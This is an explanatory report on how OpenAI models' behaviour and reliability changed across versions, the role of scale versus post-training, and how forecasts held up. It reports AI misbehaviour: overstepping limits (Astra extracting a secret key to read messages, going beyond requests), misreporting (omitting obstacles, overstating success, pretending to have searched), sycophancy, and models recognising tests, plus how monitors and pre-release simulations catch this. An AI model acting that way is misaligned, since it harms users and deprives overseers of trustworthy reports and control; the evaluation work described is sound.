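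The difference between 12% and 0.4% suggests that Astra obeys a stated limit much more reliably than one it has to infer. Users can state their limits, but they can't list every action they would object to. Astra may also have attacked because it had noticed that the projects were simulated. Its reasoning often raised that possibility, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions.

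The best evidence about ordinary work comes from OpenAI's replay of 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%) and 34 times for Astra (0.063%). Astra's rate was about half of Sol's, a much smaller improvement than the fall from 48% to zero. Despite its lower total, Astra was more likely than Sol to search for login credentials. In one case, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read messages.

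Astra also recognised more often than Sol that it was being tested, in 9.6% of the replayed tasks against 2.8%. A model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested. But even without the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Suspicion that the models voiced therefore doesn't explain the result, though suspicion they didn't voice might explain some of it.

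### Changes within a generation

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first version, accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many users took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

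Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, showed that the tests did not support that conclusion. Every number in the first test was prime. The March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always answered "not prime", so neither was checking the numbers. The June model would have scored very well on a test with only composite numbers. The programs failed largely because the June model had added formatting marks around its code, which the researchers' software tried to run as part of the program.

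Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test, and the drop in accuracy was then smaller, from 84% to 51%. The formatting result is still informative about controllability, because the newer version was less likely to comply when asked for only code. Software that ran GPT-4's output directly would have suddenly broken, even if the code itself was as good as before.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 caused a different failure, sycophancy. The model praised poor ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the rewards that had limited flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with users, so a model can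 please people in the moment while becoming worse at what they need. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

Updates to an existing model can also bring larger gains than a new version. On OpenAI's difficult prompts about violent crime, the share of safe responses rose only from 0.901 for GPT-5.3 Instant to 0.913 for GPT-5.5 Instant. Two updates to GPT-5.5 Instant, in May and June 2026, then raised it to 0.967. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower, at 0.959. On prompts about extremism, GPT-5.5 Instant initially scored 0.925, below GPT-5.3 Instant's 0.943.

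Progress remains uneven in the newest models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's safety report for the November releases. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also easier to jailbreak at first. OpenAI made them refuse more high-risk requests before release, but this only partly offset the weakness.

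## How much of the improvement comes from scale alone?

Scale accounts for much of the growth in models' knowledge, less of their progress in reasoning, and even less of their progress in following instructions. Larger models respond better to some kinds of post-training, so scale can help make models more controllable, but it isn't enough by itself. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate exactly how much of its models' improvement comes from scale, because the company doesn't disclose how much compute it uses to train them.

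### The claim that alignment emerges with scale

DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman made a strong case for scale in a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that OpenAI had used five times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3.5, and that alignment was one of the main capabilities to emerge with each tenfold increase in compute. Many people had expected after GPT-3 that language models would stay toxic and biased, but Suleyman said that "the larger they get, the better job we can do at aligning them".

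This could mean that scale alone makes models behave as intended, in which case a developer can expect any larger model to be easier to control. It could also mean that scale makes post-training work better, in which case the developer still has to do the post-training, and a larger model without it may be no easier to control.

Suleyman's description of his own product fits the second reading. He was then running Inflection AI, whose chatbot, Pi, used one of the company's smaller models. He credited Pi's behaviour to very aggressive fine-tuning and a lot of RLHF, and said no known jailbreak worked on it. Inflection had also deliberately made Pi less general than other chatbots, and it did not write code. Narrowing a product this way makes it easier to control, whatever the size of its model.

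The improvement since GPT-3 doesn't show how much scale contributes by itself, because OpenAI introduced RLHF during the same years. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, a gain that size can't explain. GPT-4's improvement in refusing disallowed requests also looks too large to come from scale alone. Suleyman puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than one order of magnitude apart in scale, yet GPT-4, which had months of additional safety training, responded to disallowed requests 82% less often.

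### How much compute OpenAI used

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of models whose developers don't publish it. The last row of the table is a separate calculation for GPT-4.5.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | Hardware and training time |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 times | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 times | Benchmark scores |
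| GPT-4.5 | 1.2–5.7 × 10²⁶ | 6–27 times | Hardware and training time |

OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's training compute, so Suleyman's "five times" is hard to check. Dividing Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 by five gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5. That is plausible, because OpenAI has usually increased compute about a hundredfold between whole-number generations, and GPT-3.5 came partway between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

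The two estimates for GPT-4.5 differ by a factor of two to nine. To get the lower one, Epoch AI took models with known compute, fitted an S-shaped curve to their scores on each benchmark, and read off the compute that would produce GPT-4.5's scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

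The higher range comes from another analysis by Epoch AI, which assumed that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its maximum, the total would be between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ operations. This range is probably the better estimate for GPT-4.5 because it does not depend on the model's test scores.

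Estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores can't show how much scale improves those scores. The method assumes a relation between compute and performance, so it would overestimate the compute used for a model that did well because of better post-training.

There is no comparable figure for GPT-5, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely did use less, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. A year before GPT-6's release, Epoch AI expected it to use more than either. Artificial Analysis notes that OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-6 Astra's size, and there seems to be no public estimate of its training compute.

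These figures cover only the final training run. Developers also use compute to try out methods, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably needed more compute than GPT-4.5 once those experiments are included. Based on press reports, it estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Gains from better training methods can therefore depend partly on scale too, because finding those methods can take a great deal of compute.

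Even so, the final training runs grew surprisingly little. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models, including o3, used less than three times its training compute. That is a smaller increase than Suleyman's figure for the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Yet o3 could solve problems far beyond GPT-4, so most of that progress must have come from something other than larger final runs.

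### What open models achieve with a given amount of compute

Developers of open models often publish the models' size and training data, so outsiders can calculate the compute directly. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Hanlin Zhang, Jikai Jin and colleagues used about 7,000 such models from 2022 to 2026 to study what score a developer could reach after post-training with a given amount of pre-training compute.

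They estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, because the single highest score might be a fluke. Their formula is:

attainable score = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

Here z is the logarithm of pre-training compute, y₀ is the score at very low compute, and y₀ + L is the highest score the curve can reach. β sets how steeply scores rise with compute, and σ is the usual S-shaped function.

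The researchers penalised errors unequally to put the curve near the top of the scores, rather than through the middle as an ordinary fit would. In simplified form, a model that scores above the curve adds 0.98 times its distance from the curve to the total error, while a model below it adds only 0.02 times its distance. Suppose 100 models used the same compute and two scored above the curve. Raising the curve by one point would reduce the error for those two by 2 × 0.98, or 1.96, and increase it for the other 98 by 98 × 0.02, also 1.96. These changes cancel out, so the total error is lowest when about 2% of models score above the curve.

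The table shows the attainable scores at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4.

| Test | Content | Attainable score | Change over time at fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Explicit instructions | 82.8% | Some rise |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder academic and professional questions | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | Clear rise |
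| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |

Open models scored about the same on IFEval as GPT-4 did in 2023. The scoring may not be identical, but these models could apparently follow explicit instructions about as well with far less compute.

The researchers checked whether the curves changed over time by dividing the models into four successive periods, the last ending in March 2025, and testing the curve fitted to each period on the next. If better training methods had raised the attainable score, more than 2% of the newer models would have beaten the old curve. On four of the six tests, the share that did was within two percentage points of that 2%. On those four tests, a developer who wanted to beat the best existing models mostly needed more compute.

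This check detects a curve that is too low better than one that is too high. If every new model fell far below the curve, the share above it would be 0%, only two points from the target. The researchers therefore also measured how far scores were from the curve, and that result was stable too. Including compute in the forecast reduced this error by about a fifth compared with predicting the same attainable score for every model. A fifth understates how much compute matters, because even a perfect curve would leave some error, but scores still vary a lot between models after accounting for compute.

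The old curves still held in a later test on about 2,400 models outside the original data, released up to March 2026. The exception was mathematics, where the attainable score rose mainly for models with the most pre-training compute and hardly at all for those with little. Newer methods seem to have improved mathematical reasoning by making better use of a strong base model.

Gains look larger for models of a fixed size, but some of that improvement came from training on more data, which is a form of scale. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the estimated attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. By the usual formula, training a model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.5 times as much compute as training one of the same size on 2 trillion.

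More compute seems to raise a model's general ability, while other choices seem to determine its particular strengths. Zhang and colleagues reduced the six scores to a few underlying measures. Three of these accounted for about 95% of the variation, but only one clearly rose with compute.

None of this proves that compute caused the higher scores. Developers that can afford more compute also tend to have better data and more researchers, and the curve attributes the effects of all three to compute. The curve can also underestimate what large models could achieve with their compute if developers have used a better post-training method only on small models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that compute is not the only cause and present the curves as a guide to what developers achieve with current methods.

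### Experiments that changed the size and kept the method

Training models of several sizes by the same method is a better test of what causes the improvement. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published three such studies in 2022 and 2023, using models much weaker than today's.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. RLHF lowered the small models' scores on a range of standard tests. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, scored higher after RLHF when they answered without worked examples, and about the same when they had examples. A large model could therefore learn to be a better assistant without losing other abilities.

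Ganguli and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing Suleyman's claim in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They paid people to try to provoke harmful responses from models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four versions:

- a plain language model;
- the same model with a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless;
- a version that wrote several responses and used a separate model to choose the least harmful;
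- a model trained with RLHF.

Of the four versions, only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. If alignment emerged from scale alone, the plain model should have improved too, so this result supports the more modest reading of Suleyman's claim.

At every size, the version that chose among several responses was the hardest to attack, ahead of the RLHF version, although it often resisted by being evasive. A developer could therefore make a small model more resistant by adding such a filter, but the resulting system would be somewhat less useful.

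The third study, *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), tested whether models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters and different amounts of RLHF could avoid stereotypes and discrimination when asked. The ability appeared at about 22 billion parameters and generally improved with size and further RLHF. This is the best historical evidence for a threshold, since a model can't follow a request to be unbiased unless it understands what that means.

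*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (Liu et al., 2024) found that a model with 3.8 billion parameters could correct itself well after suitable safety training. Better training had reduced the size threshold for this kind of control by a factor of almost six, though smaller models were still worse than larger ones at understanding social norms.

Newer comparisons within OpenAI's model families are less controlled, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the models' sizes and price is only a rough guide to size. Their results also conflict. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Sol and Luna with methods similar to Astra's, yet Sol resists attacks hidden in outside content less well than the more expensive Astra. Among the GPT-5.6 models, however, the mid-priced Terra did better than the flagship Sol both at resisting such attacks and at avoiding harmful actions in workplace software.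 If larger size helps with these tasks, differences in training can outweigh that benefit.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and smaller models

GPT-4.5 is the closest of OpenAI's models to a test of larger pre-training, because OpenAI greatly increased its compute without adding the reasoning stage. It recalled facts far better than GPT-4o and followed instructions better.

Pre-training on GPT-4.5's scale was clearly not necessary for the gains in the second result, even though that result looks like evidence that scale improves control. The much cheaper GPT-4.1 and o3-mini came within five points of GPT-4.5 on OpenAI's hard test of instruction-following, and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 by almost six points on IFEval. Epoch AI thinks o3-mini probably used less than 10²⁵ FLOP because it is small. That is less than half of GPT-4's compute and a small fraction of GPT-4.5's.

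OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 followed instructions much better, both in single requests and in conversations. It was worse at recalling facts without web access. One would expect this if factual recall depends mainly on pre-training and controllability mainly on post-training, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

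GPT-5's smaller compute budget led some people to conclude that scaling had stopped working. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that continuing the earlier trend would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP to pre-train GPT-5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models and saw this as a disaster.

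But OpenAI could have chosen a smaller model even if larger pre-training runs still produced better models, because post-training had become a cheaper way to improve them. Epoch AI estimates that developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. With the methods behind reasoning models, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If pre-training costs $200 million and post-training costs $2 million, tripling pre-training adds $400 million, while tripling post-training adds $4 million.

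OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI suggests that the company lacked the time, the compute for experiments and enough suitable training data, while competitors were releasing better coding models. A smaller model was quicker to experiment with and is cheaper to run. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 therefore shows that additional money was better spent on post-training in 2025, but it doesn't show that pre-training had reached a limit.

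That advantage is temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to match it in eight months, and further increases would be expensive. Progress in newer reasoning models may therefore depend on scale again, with much more of the compute going to reinforcement learning.

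GPT-6 Luna is a more recent example of a cheap model catching up. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%*, Luna at higher effort matches GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's factuality test at about a hundredth of the cost. That cost is what customers pay to use the model, so it doesn't show that the compute needed fell a hundredfold, and it isn't a direct measure of training.

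Luna's input and output prices are each a fortieth of GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional prices. If OpenAI used those prices in its comparison, the remaining factor of 2.5 must come from something else, such as Luna using fewer tokens. Prices also depend on how efficiently OpenAI runs its models. Franzen reports that OpenAI credited the price cuts to running the models more efficiently and to better caching, which avoids processing the same text repeatedly. OpenAI may also have used larger models to generate training data for Luna, in which case some of Luna's accuracy depends on compute used outside its own training run.

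Luna matched Sol on factual errors but wasn't as good in general. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) reports that the only independent measurement at launch showed no overall gain for the new Sol and a decline for Luna compared with its predecessor. One early measurement is weak evidence, but it is consistent with OpenAI's result, which covers only one test, and a model can do better on that test by making fewer claims.

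### What other improvements are worth in compute

Researchers sometimes express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same result without it. If a new method lets a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP match an older one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the method's gain is tenfold.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Main limitation |
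|---|---|---|
| More efficient training methods | About 4 times a year | An assumption, not a measurement |
| Reasoning training | About 10 times the pre-training compute | Varies considerably between tests |
| Example answers and RLHF | More than 100 times | Human preferences in 2022 only |

The first figure comes from tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, which uses it to compare successive models. If it held from GPT-4's release to GPT-6 Astra's, three and a half years later, a developer could then reach GPT-4's level with about 1/130 of the original compute. Suleyman described a similar trend in 2023. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and three years later developers were getting similar performance from models with about 2 billion. He added that total training compute had fallen much less than model size, because the smaller models needed more training.

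Epoch AI calls its tenfold figure for reasoning training a rough estimate from limited data. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training matches one that would otherwise have cost $202 million, so the total cost falls by a factor of about nine. The gain is largest where working through a problem helps, as in mathematics and coding, and would be much smaller on a test of obscure facts such as birthdays.

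Labellers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model about 135 times its size. This result applies only to which responses people liked, and the small model did not gain the larger one's knowledge.

Multiplying the three figures would therefore be a mistake, because each measures a different result. The gains can also overlap. For example, a more efficient pre-training method might mainly improve a model's mathematics, which reasoning training would have improved anyway.

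Thinking time is harder to convert because it doesn't change the trained model. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 43 at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at high and 57 at the maximum. (OpenAI's announcement gives 61.2, so the two sets of scores probably come from different versions of the index.) The 14-point difference between the lowest and highest settings is far larger than the 0.3-point difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in that announcement. Nine of the 14 points come from the increase from low to medium effort.

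Those 14 points depend partly on training as well as thinking time, because a model without reasoning training often can't make good use of extra time.

### Knowledge, reasoning and control

Knowledge depends most directly on scale. Zhang and colleagues found that base models already score close to the attainable limit on MMLU-Pro, so post-training could add little and larger models kept their advantage. GPT-4's base model likewise had nearly the same exam accuracy as the finished model. Reasoning doesn't remove the difference either, since o4-mini answered far fewer PersonQA questions correctly than the larger o3. A web search can supply some of the knowledge a small model lacks. Scale doesn't determine whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the knowledge, which is why GPT-5.5 still guessed so often despite its broad knowledge.

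In mathematics, by contrast, base models score well below the level they can reach after post-training. But reinforcement learning still depends on how capable the pre-trained model is. tmychow quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that developers first scaled models up because "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". He also cites experiments with open models in which reinforcement learning worked much better after more pre-training. A developer who cuts pre-training too far may therefore gain less from every later stage of training, and the tenfold saving from reasoning training can't be repeated indefinitely.

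Base models also score well below the attainable limit on IFEval. Much of the improvement in control since GPT-4 has come from training aimed at specific failures. Guo and colleagues, for example, made GPT-5 Mini better at handling conflicting instructions without changing its size. A larger model may be better at understanding a complicated policy or recognising a disguised attack, but it still has to learn whose instructions take priority and when to stop. A more capable model can also do more harm when it fails to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5 but more often went beyond what its users asked for.

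## How well did forecasts about GPT-4's successors turn out?

Forecasters were right that GPT-4's successors would be much more capable, but most were too optimistic about when the models would become reliable. Predictions that false answers would largely disappear by 2025 were wrong. Mustafa Suleyman's forecast that models would behave consistently at about the level of GPT-6 was close on the date but only partly right about the behaviour. OpenAI can now forecast how often a finished model will misbehave, typically to within a factor of about 1.5, though its worst forecast was off by a factor of 21.

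### An outsider's forecast of GPT-4

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, Stephen McAleese forecast in a blog post, *GPT-4 Predictions*, that the model would score 78.9% on MMLU, a figure he later gave as 79.4%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%. McAleese worked from public information because he had no access to OpenAI's small models.

McAleese first estimated GPT-4's training compute. He assumed that OpenAI would use 2,000 to 15,000 Nvidia A100 chips for one to six months, which gave a middle estimate of 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 18 times GPT-3's compute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3, so he assumed that it would have the same 175 billion parameters. Published scaling laws suggested training a model of that size on about 4 trillion tokens.

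He then put these numbers into Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss:

1.69 + 0.06 + 0.12 = 1.87

The first number is the irreducible loss, the second comes from the model's limited size, and the third from its limited data. GPT-3 had trained on only 300 billion tokens, so its third number was 0.25 and its total loss was 2.00. Nearly all of the predicted improvement therefore came from more data.

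McAleese converted loss into accuracy by fitting a straight line to earlier models' MMLU scores. Each reduction of 0.01 in loss adds about two percentage points on that line. The fit was poor, since GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher had almost the same calculated loss but scored 43.9% and 60.0%. A straight line also can't hold at low losses, because it passes 100% before the loss reaches its minimum of 1.69.

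The larger mistake was in the first step. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute is nearly four times McAleese's. If he had doubled both the parameters and the tokens, which quadruples the compute, his formula would have given a loss of about 1.84, and his line would have given an accuracy of about 86%. That accuracy is almost exactly right, but the line is so rough that some of the agreement must be luck.

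McAleese considered his forecast fairly accurate, with an error of about 8%. The forecast looks worse when measured by wrong answers, because he expected GPT-4 to make about 50% more mistakes than it did. His other predictions were also mixed.

| Feature | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
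| Context window | 8,192 tokens | 8,192 tokens, or 32,768 in a second version |
| Release | Around the middle of 2023 | 14 March 2023 |

The mistake about images also came from Altman, who had said that GPT-4 would handle only text. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming results was more accurate, partly because the company knew its own plans and could measure small models.

### Altman's forecast and the reports of diminishing returns

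In spring 2024, Altman told an audience at Stanford University that he could predict with a high degree of scientific certainty that GPT-5 would be a lot smarter than GPT-4, and GPT-6 a lot smarter than GPT-5. He named no test, date or size of improvement, so the fairest test of his forecast is whether each model clearly beat its predecessor on a broad range of benchmarks. Both did, according to Epoch AI's benchmark comparisons.

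The forecast was correct, but it was a safe one, because OpenAI could wait to use the name GPT-5 until it had a good enough model. The company spent much of 2024 on a large model code-named Orion, which many people expected to become GPT-5, but released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5.

In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Other news organisations reported similar disappointments at rival companies. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Altman replied on X that there was no wall.

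Both sides were partly right. The reports were correct that larger pre-training runs had become a poor way to spend extra money, but GPT-4.5 still recalled facts far better than GPT-4o.

Many readers wrongly drew the broader conclusion that AI progress was about to slow down. Benchmark scores went on to rise faster than before. Most of the next gains came from the method behind reasoning models, the first of which OpenAI had released two months before the reports appeared. People who extrapolated from pre-training alone overlooked this method.

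### The forecasts about hallucinations

Suleyman made the boldest prediction. In June 2023, while running Inflection AI, he wrote on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025", Nieman Lab reported. Several AI experts then discussed a bet on how long it would take to reduce AI falsehoods.

His wording is ambiguous because "by 2025" could mean the beginning or the end of that year, and "largely eliminated" has no agreed threshold. If it means that nine out of ten errors are gone, the models fell well short on SimpleQA. GPT-4o got most questions wrong at the beginning of 2025, and an updated GPT-5 Instant still got about half wrong that October.

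Ordinary use is an easier test, but even there GPT-5's reduction in errors compared with o3 was about 80%, short of the predicted 90%. A large reduction was also easier to achieve because o3 was error-prone. The prediction was therefore wrong on either date.

Altman was more cautious. In mid-2023 he said he expected the problem to be in a much better place within a year and a half to two years, which put his deadline between late 2024 and mid-2025. O'Brien (2023), reporting for the Associated Press, covered experts who doubted that it could be fixed. Altman was right that it would improve, but his date was slightly early. Results were still mixed in the last months of his forecast period, and the large improvement came with GPT-5 in August 2025.

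In April 2024, a former Google AI researcher predicted that hallucinations would be solvable within a year, according to Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024). That deadline fell in April 2025, the month OpenAI released o3. "Solvable" is a weaker claim than "solved", and Google has since shown with its Gemini 4 models that developers can suppress most wrong guesses, but it released those models a year and a half after the deadline.

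Hallucination depends partly on whether developers train their models to abstain, but these forecasters seem to have treated it as a single defect that steady progress would remove.

### Suleyman's forecast of consistent behaviour

By June 2024, Suleyman was running Microsoft's AI division and had become more careful. He told the investor Seth Rosenberg that models would act mostly on their own within two years, but that consistent behaviour would take two more generations. He estimated that consistent behaviour would require up to 100 times more computing power, at "GPT-6 level", and might take another two years. He said 80% accuracy was not enough for a model to take actions in new applications, because users need 99% to keep trusting it. The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed for reliable AI* summarises the interview.

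He was thinking of function calls, the requests a model sends to other software. Unlike a slightly wrong sentence, which a person can still understand, a slightly wrong account number is useless to a payment program. Small errors also accumulate over a task, as in a ten-step arithmetic problem. The table shows the chance of finishing a task if the steps succeed independently and any failure ruins the task.

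| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A ten-step task is practical at 99% accuracy per step but not at 80%. Even 99% is too low for longer tasks, and a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one session. Real agents do better than the table's figures when they notice and fix their mistakes, but they may do worse when one misunderstanding affects every later step.

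Suleyman predicted the timing well. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a little over two years after the interview. But a version number is only a label, so the release is weak evidence about whether the technology developed as he expected.

Suleyman's compute forecast can't be scored, because OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used for Astra. A hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 would be about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It looks doubtful that consistency required so much compute, because GPT-5 followed instructions much better than GPT-4.5, probably with less compute. Suleyman said in the interview that model size was becoming less important, and that Microsoft's small Phi 3 model could match or beat GPT-3.5.

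### Whether the models became reliable

An average success rate doesn't show whether a user can depend on a model. Suppose one agent always completes the same 80 out of 100 tasks and always fails the other 20, while a second has an 80% chance of completing each task. Both average 80%, but only the first agent's user can learn which tasks to delegate.

Researchers distinguish the two with pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. For four runs, the first agent scores 80% and the second 0.8⁴, or 41%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses this measure to study why an agent can succeed at a task once and then fail when it repeats the task. It examines three possible causes: randomness in the model and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the plan the agent chooses.

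Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposed a broader set of twelve measures, borrowing ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as a reworded request or a failing tool, predictability, and the harm that failures cause. For consistency of results, they use:

consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

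Here p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. A task the agent completes half the time scores 0, the least predictable result. At Suleyman's 80%, the score is 0.36, and at 99% it is 0.96. A task the agent always fails scores 1, because the measure is designed to ignore ability. A weak agent can be perfectly consistent, which is useful if its user knows its limits.

The researchers tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only a little, and the leading developers' models were about equally reliable. Consistency and predictability needed the most work. The overall reliability score leaves out harm, because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

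This is good evidence that reliability doesn't automatically follow from capability, and it counts against Suleyman's expectation for most of the period he covered. But the study first appeared in February 2026, seven months before GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether his forecast had come true by the end of that period.

How well the forecasts held up for Astra depends on the task. Under OpenAI's test conditions, it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks scored with partial credit. Both scores are far below 99%, but the benchmarks are deliberately hard, so they don't measure how often Astra fails at routine work.

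Repeated runs matter on SRE-Bench, where a model has to work out how a program functions without seeing the source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The 99.2% figure meets Suleyman's threshold only if the user can recognise the correct attempt. If 88.0% is the average of the same four attempts, Astra succeeded all four times on between 54% and 84% of the tasks.

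The best evidence about everyday work comes from OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 0.06% of them, well within a limit of one failure in 100. It flagged minor misbehaviour, such as overstating its confidence or success, in 13.6%, compared with 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A user who needs an agent that rarely does anything alarming might therefore consider Suleyman's forecast fulfilled, but someone who needs to rely on every report the agent writes would not.

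### How OpenAI forecasts behaviour before release

Suleyman and Altman were predicting models that did not yet exist. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI addresses a narrower question. OpenAI simulates deployment to predict how often a finished model will misbehave once people start using it.

The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, remove identifying information, and have the new model reply to one of the user's messages in each. Another AI model labels the replies for known problems, such as forbidden content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies with each problem is the forecast. After release, they apply the same labels to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

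OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast error across the GPT-5 models it studied was a factor of 1.5. The error is the larger of the forecast and true rates divided by the smaller. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, for example, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 in 100,000 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5.

Replaying ordinary conversations shows how often a behaviour actually occurs, which a test made of difficult prompts does not, and the model is less likely to identify the replay as a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all of the conventional tests.

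The most rigorous test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers committed to their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release. They also wrote down in advance what they expected to find. The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than those based on OpenAI's difficult prompts in six of the nine categories where both were available. Overall, they were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor.

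Many of the rates had hardly changed, which made a forecast of "no change" hard to beat. The simulation was closer than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and these are the changes a developer most needs to know about. Across several GPT-5 releases, the simulation predicted the direction of such changes in 12 of 13 cases involving forbidden content, compared with seven for the difficult prompts.

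The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as in how tools behave. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Engineers can probably remove many of the differences, but until they do, a reassuring forecast may be badly wrong.

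### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-5.6

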